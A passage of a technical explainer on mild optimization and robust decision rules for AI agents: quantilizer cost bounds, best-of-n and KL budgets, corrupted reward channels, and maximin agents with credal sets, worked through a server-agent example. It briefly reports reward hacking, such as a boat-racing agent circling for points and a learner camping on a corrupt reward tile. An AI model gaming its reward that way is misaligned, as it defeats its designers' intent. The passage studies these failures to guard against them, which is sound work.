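Let c(a) be the hidden cost of action a, meaning the harm that the proxy U leaves out, and suppose for now that it is never negative. A q-quantilizer makes no action more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the base distribution γ. Multiplying each action's probability by its cost and adding up gives

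$$\mathbb{E}_{Q_q}[c]=\sum_a Q_q(a)\,c(a)\ \le\ \sum_a \frac{\gamma(a)}{q}\,c(a)=\frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_\gamma[c]$$

Jessica Taylor proved this bound when she introduced quantilizers. According to MIRI's summary, a 0.1-quantilizer causes at most 10 times as much harm on average as following the base distribution, and a 0.01-quantilizer at most 100 times as much. The bound holds for every nonnegative c, so the designer doesn't need to know which actions are harmful, or why.

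Read backwards, the bound is a rule for q. If C is the largest average cost that the designer will tolerate, then

$$q\ \ge\ \frac{\mathbb{E}_\gamma[c]}{C}$$

The server agent's proxy is the payoff, which ignores failures, so the hidden cost of each action is 100 times its failure probability. When s is 0.01, the hidden costs are 0 for waiting, 1 for the routine job, 4 for the ambitious job and 20 for the shortcut. The base distribution's average cost is therefore 0.40 × 1 + 0.09 × 4 + 0.01 × 20 = 0.96. A designer who can tolerate an average cost of 9.6 per decision may set q as low as 0.1, while one who can tolerate only 1.92 needs a q of at least 0.5.

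At q = 0.1 the agent's actual cost is 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 20 = 5.6, well inside the limit. If the shortcut were the only action with a cost, it would need a cost of 96 at its base probability of 0.01 to give the same base average of 0.96. The quantilizer would take it one time in ten, so the agent's cost would be 9.6. At q = 0.5 the actual cost equals the bound of 1.92, because the slice contains every action that has a cost and doubles the probability of each.

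The rule depends on an accurate estimate of the base cost. The shortcut contributes about a fifth of the 0.96, but a log of 100 actions has a 37 per cent chance of containing no shortcuts.

Still, the designer needs a rule like this, because trial and error is a poor way to find q. Demski and Garrabrant describe the parameter as a knob that seems to improve performance as the designer turns it, while the risk grows until the system fails, possibly suddenly. On the servers, the proxy keeps rising as q falls below 0.5 while the true value drops, so a designer who watches only the proxy has reason to keep lowering q.

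### The best guarantee against an unknown cost

Taylor also proved that no other policy with the same guarantee has a higher expected proxy. Suppose that a policy π has an expected cost at most 1/q times that of the base distribution γ, for every cost function. Then π cannot give any action a more probability than the quantilizer's ceiling of γ(a)/q, because a cost function that was zero everywhere except at a would then violate the bound. The q-quantilizer gets the highest expected proxy under these ceilings because it fills the top-ranked action up to its ceiling, then the next one, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1.

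The argument leaves q itself open, but a small extension settles it. Suppose the designer knows only that the hidden cost averages at most k over the base distribution, and wants the policy whose true value is highest in the worst case:

$$\max_\pi\ \min_{\substack{c\ge 0\\ \mathbb{E}_\gamma[c]\le k}}\ \mathbb{E}_\pi[U-c]\;=\;\max_\pi\left(\mathbb{E}_\pi[U]-k\,\max_a\frac{\pi(a)}{\gamma(a)}\right)$$

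This is maximin with a set of cost functions in place of the set of world models. The worst cost function puts the whole cost on the action that π makes more likely by the largest factor, which gives the right-hand side. If that factor is 1/q, the best policy is the q-quantilizer, so the designer only has to find the q that maximises the expected proxy minus k/q.

For the server agent, the answer changes at three values of k:

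| Average hidden cost of the base distribution, k | Best q |
|---|---|
| Below 0.02 | 0.01 |
| 0.02 to 0.32 | 0.1 |
| 0.32 to 2.82 | 0.5 |
| Above 2.82 | 1 |

The true k of 0.96 gives q = 0.5, with a guaranteed value of 5.64 − 1.92 = 3.72. At q = 0.1 the guaranteed value is 8.20 − 9.60 = −1.40. A designer who set the tolerable cost at 9.6 would have accepted q = 0.1 without noticing that the proxy gain might be smaller than the cost. If k is above 2.82, no quantilizer can guarantee a positive value, and a designer who is sure that switching the agent off is harmless should switch it off.

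With four actions, the best q moves in jumps. Suppose instead that the base distribution is spread evenly over many actions whose proxy scores run evenly from 0 to 1. The top fraction q of actions then has an average score of 1 − q/2, so the guarantee is 1 − q/2 − k/q, which is highest at q = √(2k) as long as k is at most 0.5. If the average hidden cost k is 0.005, the best q is 0.1 and the guarantee is 0.90. If k were actually four times that, the best q would be 0.2, and keeping q at 0.1 would give a guarantee of 0.75 instead of 0.80. In this case, then, a moderate error in k lowers the guarantee only slightly.

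### Where the likeness to a credal set ends

A set of world models limits how the costs of different actions can relate to each other. In every model in the server agent's credal set, for example, the shortcut was twenty times as likely to fail as the routine job. The quantilizer's set of cost functions has no such limit, because it contains every nonnegative function with a low enough average, including functions that assign the whole cost to one action.

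This makes the quantilizer harder to mislead. Mistakenly giving the shortcut the same failure probability as the routine job led the maximin agent to take it, but doesn't affect the quantilizer, which never uses failure probabilities. The quantilizer needs a high enough estimate of k and nonnegative hidden costs, which is a much weaker requirement than having a list of models that includes the true one.

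But the missing ties also make the quantilizer slow to benefit from evidence. If the technicians complete 100 jobs without a failure, a credal set can narrow, which also improves the agent's view of the other jobs. A quantilizer has nothing to update, though its designer can lower the estimate of k after a good run. Doing so relaxes the ceiling on every action by the same factor, including actions that nobody tried.

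The set of cost functions also explains why a quantilizer at its most cautious imitates the base distribution instead of waiting. The base distribution is the only policy whose average cost the designer knows anything about, and waiting, like any other action, could have a hidden cost.

Randomising also matters more for the quantilizer than it did for the maximin agent on the servers. The worst cost function depends on the agent's own probabilities. An agent that always takes action a raises that action's probability from γ(a) to 1, a factor of 1/γ(a), which is 100 for the shortcut.

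### When another policy has the better guarantee

The theorem assumes that hidden rewards are never positive. Carey asks what happens under other assumptions, keeping the requirement that the hidden reward averages at least −k over the demonstrations. His results can be written with h for the largest possible hidden bonus and L for the largest possible hidden loss:

| Limits on the hidden reward | Policy with the best guarantee | Guaranteed value |
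|---|---|---|
| At most h, no limit on losses | q-quantilizer | Expected proxy − k/q − h(1 − q)/q |
| At least −L, no limit on bonuses | Optimizing or imitating | The larger of (highest proxy − L) and (base proxy − k) |
| No limit either way | Imitating | Base proxy − k |

A hidden bonus on ordinary actions can weaken the quantilizer's guarantee because it can offset larger losses on other actions. Suppose the company's backups run only while the servers are idle, so waiting has a benefit that nobody wrote down. The quantilizer at q = 0.5 never waits, so it loses that benefit. The bonus also raises the base average, so the other actions could be worse than before without pulling the average below −k. With k = 0.96 and a bonus of h = 1, the best q is still 0.5, but its guarantee falls from 3.72 to 2.72. With h = 2, the guarantee at q = 0.5 falls to 1.72, and plain imitation does better, at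 1.86.

When hidden losses are bounded but hidden bonuses are not, an intermediate q is never best. The worst hidden reward assigns the largest loss to every action in the slice and enough bonus to the omitted actions to keep the base average up. The quantilizer then has the same loss as a full optimizer but a lower proxy score. In the server example, where a failure subtracts 100, optimizing guarantees 10 − 100 = −90 and imitating guarantees 1.86. Optimizing would be better only if the largest hidden loss were below 8.14.

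If losses and bonuses can both be arbitrarily large, any departure from the base distribution can do unlimited harm. The departure makes some action more likely and another less likely, and under the base distribution an arbitrarily large bonus on the second can balance an arbitrarily large loss on the first.

The choice between these cases depends on what the designer knows about the task. Carey's experiments fit the theory poorly. He compared quantilizers with imitators and with agents trained to maximize the proxy in simulations of the car between two hills, a one-legged hopping robot, and video pinball. Only pinball met the condition for a quantilizer guarantee, since its one hidden requirement was a penalty for trapping the ball between two bumpers. The quantilizers beat the maximizing agents in all three tasks, but they clearly beat the imitators only with the hopping robot, where they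 had no guarantee, and only at q = 0.01. In the other two tasks they did somewhat worse than the imitators.

One explanation may be the amount of data. Carey's quantilizers learned by imitating the top-ranked demonstrations, and a small q leaves few of them. The top 1 per cent was about 38 of 3,835 demonstrations for the hopping robot, and about four of 380 for pinball. Carey notes that his quantilizers only approximate the distribution that the theorems describe. The number of demonstrations therefore sets a practical lower limit on q, regardless of how much harm is tolerable. An agent that samples from a model of the base distribution has a similar limit, because it needs about 1/q samples to find one action in the top fraction q.

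### Whether to cut off the top as well

The actions at the top of the ranking are most likely to have inflated scores, so a natural suggestion is to leave them out and sample from, say, the 90th to the 99th percentile. At q = 0.5, leaving out the top 1 per cent would have raised the server agent's earnings from 3.72 to 4, because without the shortcut it would do only routine and ambitious jobs, each worth 4.

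The optimality theorem doesn't support dropping the top-scoring actions. Under its assumption, a cost function that puts the cost on the best-scoring actions is just as admissible as one that puts it on mediocre actions, as long as the base average is the same. Dropping the top actions therefore lowers the proxy score without improving the worst case.

A designer with a more specific suspicion can build it into the assumption. If hidden costs in the top 1 per cent of actions could be a hundred times larger than the base average would otherwise allow, the worst-case calculation lowers the ceiling on each of those actions from γ(a)/q to γ(a)/(100q). As the suspected costs grow, the ceiling approaches zero, and the agent eventually excludes the top 1 per cent.

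If the designer also knows how the proxy's errors are distributed, the agent no longer needs to randomise and should choose the action or percentile with the highest expected true value. But small mistakes about the tail of the errors, where there is the least data, can change that choice a great deal. Excluding the highest-scoring actions also assumes that dangerous actions are concentrated among them. If they are just as common at the 95th percentile, the agent loses proxy score without becoming safer.

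### A threshold from the number of corrupt states

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) derives a quantile level from the number of states where the reward signal is wrong. The agent moves between states, each with a true reward from 0 to 1. In a *corrupt* state, it observes a different reward. For example, a house robot's reward sensor might short-circuit in the shower and report the maximum.

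The agent first visits every state. It then lists the states whose observed reward is at least a threshold δ, picks one uniformly at random, and stays there. Suppose that at most a fraction f of the states is corrupt. Everitt and colleagues also assume that good states are plentiful: for every δ, at least a fraction 1 − δ of the states has a reward of δ or more. The chance of picking a corrupt state is then at most f/(1 − δ), and even if corrupt states are worth nothing, the expected true reward is at least

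$$\delta\left(1-\frac{f}{1-\delta}\right)$$

A higher δ leaves a shorter list of better states, so corrupt states may make up more of it. The expression is highest at δ = 1 − √f. If 0.1 per cent of the states are corrupt, δ should be about 0.97, and the agent falls short of the best possible reward by at most 0.06 per step on average. The square root comes from the same trade-off as √(2k) above, since in both cases being more selective gives the agent better options but can concentrate errors among them. Here, though, the designer sets a level of reward, and the fraction of states that exceeds it depends on the environment.

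Everitt and colleagues tried three thresholds in a grid of 25 tiles. One tile was corrupt, with an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0. One, two or four goal tiles were worth 0.9, and the empty tiles were worth 0.1. With one corrupt tile in 25, the rule gives δ = 1 − √(1/25) = 0.8. The average true rewards over 100 runs were:

| Goal tiles | δ = 0.2 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.8 | Q-learning (a standard learner) |
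|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.378 | 0.133 | 0.049 | 0.009 |
| 2 | 0.594 | 0.621 | 0.504 | 0.031 |
| 4 | 0.738 | 0.666 | 0.765 | 0.009 |

Every threshold beat Q-learning, which spent almost all its time on the corrupt tile. But with one goal tile, the recommended threshold of 0.8 was the worst of the three, by a margin far too large to be chance. Results varied so widely between runs that the smaller differences in the other rows mean little. The grid didn't satisfy the assumption about good states, which for δ = 0.8 requires at least five of the 25 tiles to be worth 0.8 or more. The grid had one, two or four. A designer who uses the formula therefore needs to know how common both good and corrupt solutions are.

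Sometimes there is direct evidence of how high good solutions score. In a boat-racing game, an agent learned to circle a lagoon hitting the same targets instead of finishing the race. Everitt and colleagues note that circling scored only about 20 per cent more than winning, so a threshold about 20 per cent below the top score would probably have included a large range of winning strategies.

They also define a version for environments where the agent can't stay in one good state. In this version, the agent samples from policies that get their reward from separate groups of states. If δ is too high, no such groups exist and the procedure fails. It would usually fail unless δ were close to 0, because an agent that has to travel spends little time in any one rewarding state. The 2017 paper leaves open when a "parameter free" agent could adapt δ as it interacts with its environment.

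### Converting between q, KL and best-of-n

Language model developers often use a simpler relative of the quantilizer called *best-of-n*. The system draws n answers from a reference model, which serves as the base distribution, scores them with a learned reward model, and returns the highest-scoring one. The designer sets n, so it helps to know which q or KL budget a given n corresponds to.

A quantilizer's KL divergence is at most ln(1/q). It equals this limit when the cut falls between two actions and is smaller when the cut falls within one. The limit is 2.30 for q = 0.1 and 4.61 for q = 0.01, and it rises by 0.69 each time q is halved.

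*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) shows that ln n − (n − 1)/n is only an upper bound on the KL divergence of best-of-n, though researchers had long treated it as the exact value. In its counterexample, a model has two equally likely answers, one better than the other. The most best-of-n can do is always give the better answer, so the divergence never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69, while the formula gives 3.62 at n = 100 and keeps growing with n. The formula is close when the model is unlikely to produce the same answer twice. If no answer has a probability above p, the paper proves that the error is at most 2n(n − 1)p, which is less than 0.0002 for n = 10 and p = 10⁻⁶. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) extends the bound to more realistic reward models and gives conditions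 under which it is exact, such as continuous rewards that are different for every answer.

The cost bound needs a different conversion, because it depends on the largest factor by which an action's probability can rise. Beirami and colleagues' formula for the best-of-n probabilities implies that this factor is at most n, the same ceiling as for a quantilizer with q = 1/n. Best-of-n therefore costs at most n times as much on average as the base distribution. The two conversions give quite different answers:

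| n | q with the same ceiling | KL of that quantilizer | KL of best-of-n, at most | q with that KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.19 | 0.82 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 2.30 | 1.40 | 0.25 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 4.61 | 3.62 | 0.027 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 6.91 | 5.91 | 0.0027 |

The second column is the better guide for a designer worried about hidden costs. Best-of-100 has about the same KL divergence as a quantilizer with q = 0.027, whose ceiling is a factor of 37, but best-of-100 can make a single rare answer nearly 100 times as likely. On the servers, best-of-10 takes the shortcut 9.6 per cent of the time, just under its ceiling of 10 per cent.

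Best-of-n is simpler than a quantilizer, but its choice beats a random draw from the base distribution less often under the same ceiling. At n = 10, when ties are negligible, it does so about 91 per cent of the time, compared with 95 per cent for the quantilizer.

A softened best-of-n picks randomly among the n samples, favouring the higher-scoring ones, so the designer has to tune both n and a temperature. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proposes Best-of-Poisson, which draws a random number of samples. It has only one parameter, yet comes very close to the highest possible reward for each KL divergence. A designer with labelled answers can also fit n to them, as *Whether or Where?* (2026) did.

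These conversions apply to a single decision, and over a sequence of decisions the ceilings multiply. An agent that makes ten independent decisions at q = 0.5 can make a particular sequence 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times as likely as it is under the base distribution. This doesn't matter if each decision causes its own separate harm, because the expected harm from each decision at most doubles, and so does the total. If the harm comes from the combination, such as ten small configuration changes that together open the network to attackers, the designer needs to set a q for the whole plan. For a plan-level q of 0.1 over ten decisions, each decision can have a q of only about 0.79. KL divergences add, so the corresponding KL budget is 2.30 nats for the plan, or 0.23 per decision.

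### What a KL budget guarantees

A KL budget of ln(1/q) doesn't guarantee the quantilizer's cost bound. With a budget of 2.30, a policy on the servers could take the shortcut 64 per cent of the time, while the quantilizer with the same divergence takes it 10 per cent of the time. If the shortcut carried all the hidden cost, the policy's average cost would be 61.5 instead of 9.6. The policy with the highest proxy score within this budget takes the shortcut 44 per cent of the time. Even with the original costs, which are spread over three actions, its average cost is 10.7, which exceeds the quantilizer's limit.

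To get a cost guarantee from a KL budget, the designer also needs an upper limit on the hidden cost of any single action. Suppose that limit is 100 and the base average is 0.96. In the worst case, all the cost comes from actions with a combined base probability of 0.0096, and a policy can raise that probability tenfold with a divergence of about 0.14. A KL budget of 0.14 therefore guarantees an average cost of at most 9.6, the same bound that a quantilizer gives with a divergence of 2.30. If neither the cost of an action nor its rarity has a limit, no positive KL budget guarantees any bound.

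KL is more informative about how much proxy score the agent can gain. Mroueh proves that if the proxy's tails under the base distribution are no heavier than those of a normal distribution, the expected gain is at most √(2σ² × KL), where σ measures the proxy's spread. Doubling this limit therefore requires four times the KL budget. Mroueh adds that a better training algorithm can't beat the limit, which depends only on the tails.

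### A KL limit and a penalty coefficient

Most training methods for language models use the penalty coefficient λ instead of a KL limit. The two are interchangeable in a single fixed problem. Mroueh explains that the best policy under a limit has the same exponential form as the best policy under a penalty, with λ chosen so that the divergence equals the limit.

The same λ can produce a different policy when payoffs are rescaled. In the server example, a λ of 2.32 leads to a divergence of 0.69. If the designer starts counting finished work in half-units, every payoff doubles, and the same λ leads to a divergence of 1.82. The agent's use of the shortcut rises from 10 to 32 per cent, though the task has not changed. A KL limit or a quantile level would have given the same policy in either unit. A designer who sets λ should therefore measure the resulting divergence, and measure it again whenever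 the reward model changes.

The limit in Mroueh's formulation also applies to the average divergence across prompts (the requests that users make), so a policy can stay close to the reference model on most prompts and depart far from it on a few. For example, a divergence of 10 on one prompt in a hundred and zero on the rest gives an average of only 0.1. A designer who wants the limit to hold on every prompt has to impose it on each one separately.

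Some methods combine a soft optimizer with a worst case over rewards, which leaves two coefficients to choose. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) studies reinforcement learning from human feedback with an agent that has a probability distribution over the reward of each answer. An imagined opponent shifts that distribution towards low rewards, subject to a penalty of β times the KL divergence from the original distribution. This lowers the effective reward of answers the agent is unsure about. If the distribution is normal, the reduction equals the variance divided by 2β.

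A small β lets the opponent shift the distribution further, so it acts like a wide credal set. A small λ has the opposite effect on caution, because it lets the agent's policy move further from the reference model. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* sets the two coefficients equal for simplicity, but notes that they have distinct roles and can differ. If they are equal, a designer who lowers their shared value to deduct more for uncertainty also lets the policy move further from the reference model.

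## Why can a maximin agent with a wide credal set end up doing nothing?

A soft optimizer at its most cautious copies behaviour that its designer trusts, but a maximin agent has no such default. Adding models to its credal set can only lower an action's worst-case value or leave it unchanged, so an agent with a very wide set chooses whichever action still has the highest worst-case value.

### When every useful action might fail

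In the server example, the designer assumed that waiting never fails, so the agent gives up even the routine job and waits once the width passes 0.05. It does this even if the routine job is actually safe, because a single model in which the job is dangerous is enough to rule it out. A wide set will nearly always contain such a model, since almost any useful action goes wrong under some plausible description of the world.

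The agent's inaction therefore depends on the assumption that waiting is safe. Suppose the set also contains models in which intruders break into neglected servers, and is wide enough to include one in which every action is certain to fail. The worst-case values are then −100 for waiting, −95 for the routine job, −92 for the ambitious job and −90 for the shortcut. Maximin picks the shortcut, just as it does at a width of zero. Since every action fails in its worst case, the worst-case values differ only because the payoffs do, and the agent takes the action with the highest payoff even though it is the riskiest. An agent that flies an aircraft or runs a ventilator has no safe way to wait, so a very wide set wouldn't make it cautious.

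### Worst cases that strike at every step

A maximin agent can be more pessimistic about plans with several steps. If its credal set is rectangular, it can assume a separate worst case at each step of a ten-step plan.

Suppose the server agent is considering a migration that earns 60 if every step works and costs 100 if any step fails. A normal step fails 1 per cent of the time, but a step with a hidden fault fails 5 per cent of the time. In a rectangular set, every step may have the fault. A non-rectangular set might allow only one faulty step, which amounts to setting Bertsimas and Sim's budget Γ to 1. The worst-case chances of completing the migration are:

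| Steps | No faulty steps | At most one faulty step | Any step may be faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 95% | 95% |
| 5 | 95% | 91% | 77% |
| 10 | 90% | 87% | 60% |
| 20 | 82% | 78% | 36% |
| 50 | 61% | 58% | 8% |

The migration is worth attempting only if its chance of success is above 62.5 per cent. With the rectangular set, which allows every step to be faulty at once, the agent rejects every migration of ten steps or more. With the set that allows at most one faulty step, it accepts migrations of up to 42 steps. The two sets contain the same uncertainty about any single step and differ only in how many steps can be faulty together. The rectangular set would be the right one if a single hidden cause could make every step faulty.

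Designers often use rectangular sets because they make planning much easier to compute. *Distributionally Robust Optimization for Sequential Decision Making* (Chen, Yu and Haskell, 2018) studies agents that move between states when both the rewards and the chances of moving from one state to another are uncertain. It requires the uncertainty in each state to be independent of the uncertainty in the others, a property called *s-rectangularity*, so the agent can plan by solving a sequence of one-stage convex problems. If a fault in one state used up part of a shared budget, the agent would have to consider the states together. The method lets the designer combine observed data with known facts such as averages, which can make the worst case in each state milder, but the worst cases can still all occur in the same plan.

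In 1994, Heger introduced a learning method in which the agent maximises its worst-case return. Cohen and Hutter report that Gaskett tested this more extreme form of pessimism in 2003 and found it more harmful than helpful. Gaskett proposed a milder version, which assumes that at each future step the agent will, with some probability, take the worst action instead of the best.

Allowing a new worst case at every step can also stop an agent from learning. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* tests an agent based on *infra-Bayesianism*, a version of Bayesian reasoning in which a hypothesis can be a credal set. In one test, the agent repeatedly chooses between two arms of a slot machine. An unknown process picks new payout probabilities at every step, between 0.3 and 0.7 for the first arm and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the second. The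 agent compares the lowest probabilities, 0.3 and 0.4, and always pulls the second arm. If the first arm paid out 70 per cent of the time and the second 40 per cent, the agent would lose 0.3 per pull and never switch.

The paper defends this behaviour because an adversary could make the first arm look attractive and then lower its odds when the agent chose it. That defence is sound if the odds can change at every step. If they were fixed at the start, the agent could learn from past pulls which arm was better, but only if its credal set allowed that inference.

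### Sets that never narrow

A credal set can be so wide that no amount of evidence narrows it. The simplest case is a set of models with no weights attached. Suppose the server agent's set contains every s from 0 to 0.1, and the agent removes a model only after observing an event to which that model assigned probability zero. Technicians then complete 10,000 routine jobs without a failure. This is extremely unlikely under the model with s = 0.1, but not impossible, so the model stays in the set and the agent keeps waiting.

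Philosophers call this *belief inertia*. Vallinder, in *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia*, shows that it can persist even when every member of the set learns by Bayes' rule. The members in this case are priors about a coin of unknown bias. A convenient family of such priors is Beta(a, b), which gives a chance of heads of a/(a + b) before any flips. After y heads in n flips, the estimate becomes

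$$\frac{a+y}{a+b+n}$$

Suppose the agent sees 500 heads and 500 tails. Under the prior Beta(9, 1), the estimated chance of heads moves from 0.9 to 0.504. Under Beta(9,000, 1,000) and Beta(900,000, 100,000), it also starts at 0.9 but moves only to 0.864 and 0.8996, respectively. With enough flips, the estimate from any one of these priors would get close to 0.5. But if nothing limits a and b, the set always contains another prior whose estimate has hardly moved, so the estimates in the set still cover everything between 0 and 1 after any number of flips.

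The philosopher James M. Joyce suggested, without endorsing it, that an agent could exclude priors with extreme starting estimates and priors that rule out some range of biases. Vallinder proves that these exclusions aren't enough. Whatever interval of starting estimates the agent allows, and whatever flips it sees, every value in that interval is still the current estimate of some prior in the set. To make learning possible, the agent has to limit the sum of a and b, which determines how much evidence it takes to move a prior's estimate. Vallinder suggests limiting the ratio of a to b, but that can't be right as stated, because the three priors above all have the same ratio.

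Limiting the sum restores learning, but the agent may still learn slowly. If the priors run from Beta(1, 99) to Beta(99, 1), the estimates after 500 heads and 500 tails lie between 0.455 and 0.545. On the servers, with the same priors, the highest estimate of the routine job's failure probability would be 99/(100 + n) after n jobs without a failure. The maximin agent waits until this estimate is below 0.05, which takes more than 1,880 jobs. A Bayesian agent with the single prior Beta(1, 1), which treats every failure probability as equally likely, would need more than 18 jobs.

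Vallinder argues that inertia is hard to avoid for anyone who thinks evidence alone should determine the credal set. Before there is any evidence, almost every prior is admissible, so such an agent stays maximally uncertain about every claim that its evidence doesn't logically settle. Joyce accepts inertia in the coin case, arguing that someone who knows nothing about the coin also doesn't know how the flips should change their mind. Vallinder finds the general result unacceptable and concludes that either the starting set must be partly a subjective choice or the set needs more structure, such as weights. This conclusion is less of a problem for the designer of an AI agent than for a philosopher of evidence, because the designer has to choose a prior anyway. The β rule, for example, gives every model a weight, and 100 jobs without a failure were enough for its agent to stop waiting.

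### Discarding models that fit badly

Another way to avoid inertia is to drop any prior that gave the evidence too low a probability. Vallinder finds two practical problems with a fixed threshold. The order in which evidence arrives can change the result, and the agent may end up with an empty set. A rule called *Alpha Cut* uses a relative threshold instead. The agent drops a prior if its probability for the evidence is below a fixed fraction of the highest probability that any prior in the set gave it, so the best-fitting prior always remains and the set is never empty.

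Peden, Radzvilas and colleagues tested Alpha Cut in a simulated betting game in *Ambiguity, Coherence and Performance* (2025). In each of 1,000 rounds, a player saw four tosses of a biased coin, then either bet on heads or tails for the next toss or abstained. The price of a bet varied at random, and the players remembered all earlier tosses. One player was a Bayesian with the prior Beta(1, 1). Another updated every prior in a set running from Beta(1, 99) to Beta(99, 1), and a third applied Alpha Cut to the same set with a fraction of 0.75.

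The two players with sets did about equally well. Both matched the Bayesian on moderately biased coins but did worse when the chance of heads was 0.1 or 0.9. In an example from Peden and colleagues, a coin with a 0.9 chance of heads has landed heads eight times out of nine, and a bet on heads costs 0.7 and pays 1. The Bayesian, whose estimate is 0.82, bets on heads, while the other two players bet on tails.

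The players with sets gave each bet's best-case expected payoff three times as much weight as its worst case, so this isn't direct evidence about maximin. A maximin player with the uncut set would have abstained in that example, because each bet loses on average under some prior in the set.

Alpha Cut can also stall when every result is the same. Peden and colleagues consider a player that starts with every possible prior and sees one toss land heads. The lowest estimate in its set rises to 0.75, and it is still 0.75 after another 199 heads. A careful server team produces this kind of unbroken run of successes. After 200 jobs without a failure, the set would still include a failure probability of 0.25, so a maximin agent would still wait.

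The stall arises because the cut depends only on each prior's probability for the next toss. Suppose the server agent instead applies the cut to the whole record, using models that each have a fixed failure probability s. The probability of 200 jobs without a failure is then (1 − s)²⁰⁰. A fraction of 0.75 removes every model with s above 0.0014, and the agent does the ambitious job. But 200 successes are weak evidence for such a low limit, since they would occur 13 per cent of the time even if s were 0.01. A fraction of 0.05 keeps values of s up to about 0.015, and the agent does the routine job. Discarding models can therefore end the paralysis, but the designer still has to choose the fraction, which is another setting for the width of the set.

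Cutting the set can also make an agent inconsistent. The player in the simulations cuts its set separately for heads and for tails, so it can overrate both. After three heads and one tail, if a bet on heads and a bet on tails each cost 0.6 and pay 1 for a win, it will buy both, spending 1.2 for a certain return of 1.

### An experiment with a trapped arm

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* also measures the benefits and drawbacks of worst-case caution. In this experiment, a slot machine has two arms that pay 1 with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3, and the agent doesn't know which is which. The world is either safe or risky, and in a risky world the better arm occasionally loses the agent 1,000.

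The Bayesian agent starts with a probability that the world is risky. The infra-Bayesian agent has no such probability. It keeps "safe" and "risky" together as a credal set and judges each arm by the worse of the two. Both agents use ordinary probabilities for which arm pays more. The researchers measured *regret*, the expected reward an agent gives up compared with the best policy for someone who knows the true world:

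| Worlds that are risky | Agent | Median regret | 95th percentile | Catastrophe rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 144 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 99% | 9.6 | 144 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 1% | 609.6 | 960 | 65% |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 | 40 | 0% |
| 1% | Bayesian, prior of 1% | 0.4 | 4.8 | 1.5% |

These Bayesian agents were greedy, meaning they always pulled the arm with the higher expected reward. Another version of the misinformed agent chose arms by sampling from its beliefs and did little better, with a median regret of 595.2.

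The figures fit runs of 100 pulls in which the trap goes off on 1 per cent of the pulls of the trapped arm. Each pull of the trapped arm then adds 9.6 to regret on average, while each pull of the worse arm in a safe world adds 0.4. The infra-Bayesian agent's median regret therefore equals that of one pull of the trapped arm in mostly risky worlds, and that of 99 pulls of the worse arm out of 100 in mostly safe worlds. The agent still acts, but it gives up the better arm almost at once and, by avoiding it, gets no evidence that it is safe.

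The difference between 9.6 and 609.6 is weaker evidence for worst-case reasoning than it looks, because it depends on giving the Bayesian agent a very bad prior. With an accurate prior, the Bayesian agent did as well as the infra-Bayesian agent in risky worlds and far better in safe ones. The prior didn't need to be accurate, either. On these figures, a greedy Bayesian agent that knows which arm gives more reward will avoid it if the probability of a risky world is above 0.4/(0.4 + 9.6), or 4 per cent. The designer only has to judge whether the probability is above or below that threshold. The infra-Bayesian agent doesn't require this judgement, but it gives up about 39 points whenever the world is safe.

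### Can worst-case reasoning gain anything without paralysis?

One critic, in an online discussion of imprecise probabilities, claims that a credal set is useful only if it lets the agent know appreciably less about the probabilities than a Bayesian agent has to. But with a set that wide, the critic says, every action looks catastrophic to a maximin agent, which can only choose the least bad. The critic applies the same objection to the plans of Bengio and Dalrymple, to the extent that they rely on finding actions that are unlikely to cause harm whatever the world is like. The critic holds this view strongly but leaves out the supporting argument.

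The server agent is a counterexample to the strongest version of the claim. With a width of 0.02, it does the routine job, and its guarantee holds for every s up to 0.02 without requiring a probability for any of those values. But the designer had to know the upper limit and the ratios between the risks. When nobody knows such limits, the dilemma is much harder to escape.

Kosoy and Alexander Appel, who developed infra-Bayesianism, have answered similar complaints by pointing out that their agents don't apply maximin to everything at once. An infra-Bayesian agent can have many hypotheses, each of which is a credal set κᵢ with an ordinary prior probability pᵢ. It finds an action's worst case within each hypothesis and then averages the results:

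$$V(a)=\sum_i p_i\,\min_{\nu\in\kappa_i}\mathbb{E}_\nu[r\mid a]$$

One sceptic objected that people don't choose policies by how well they would do if they had a fatal stroke in the next few seconds. Kosoy replied that one of the agent's hypotheses can put an upper limit on the probability of a stroke, and that the agent can learn this hypothesis and plan accordingly. On this view, an agent should assume the worst only about what it cannot learn.

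Suppose the server agent has a narrow hypothesis, in which s is at most 0.02, and a wide one, in which s could be anything up to 1. The routine job's worst-case value is 3 under the narrow hypothesis and −95 under the wide one. If the designer puts both hypotheses into one credal set, the agent waits. If the agent instead averages the two worst-case values, with probability p on the wide hypothesis, the routine job is worth 3(1 − p) − 95p, or 3 − 98p. The agent then works as long as p is below about 3 per cent.

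The two developers also point out that a hypothesis doesn't affect the decision if no action makes a difference under it. Suppose the agent gives a 90 per cent probability to a meteor that will destroy the servers whatever the agent does, an outcome worth −100, and the other 10 per cent to the narrow hypothesis. Waiting is worth −90 and the routine job −89.7, so the agent still does the routine job. If the meteor were in the same credal set as the narrow hypothesis, every action would have a worst-case value of −100 and the agent would have no reason to prefer any of them.

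This deals with the meteor, but not with hypotheses under which waiting is safe and acting is disastrous. Those still affect the decision, because under them the choice of action matters a great deal. Appel accepts that if the prior contains many hypotheses of the form "do exactly this or something terrible happens", the agent's behaviour depends sensitively on their relative probabilities. Averaging therefore makes the agent rely on a prior again, which many designers would use a credal set to avoid.

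The critic also worries that an agent's decisions can depend heavily on how its designer divides uncertainty between the set and the probabilities. In the server example, the agent waits if the narrow and wide hypotheses are in one set, but works if it averages them with a 2 per cent weight on the wide one. Kosoy and Appel show in their replies that an infra-Bayesian agent needn't be paralysed, but they don't say how a designer should divide the uncertainty.

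### Handing the decision to a mentor

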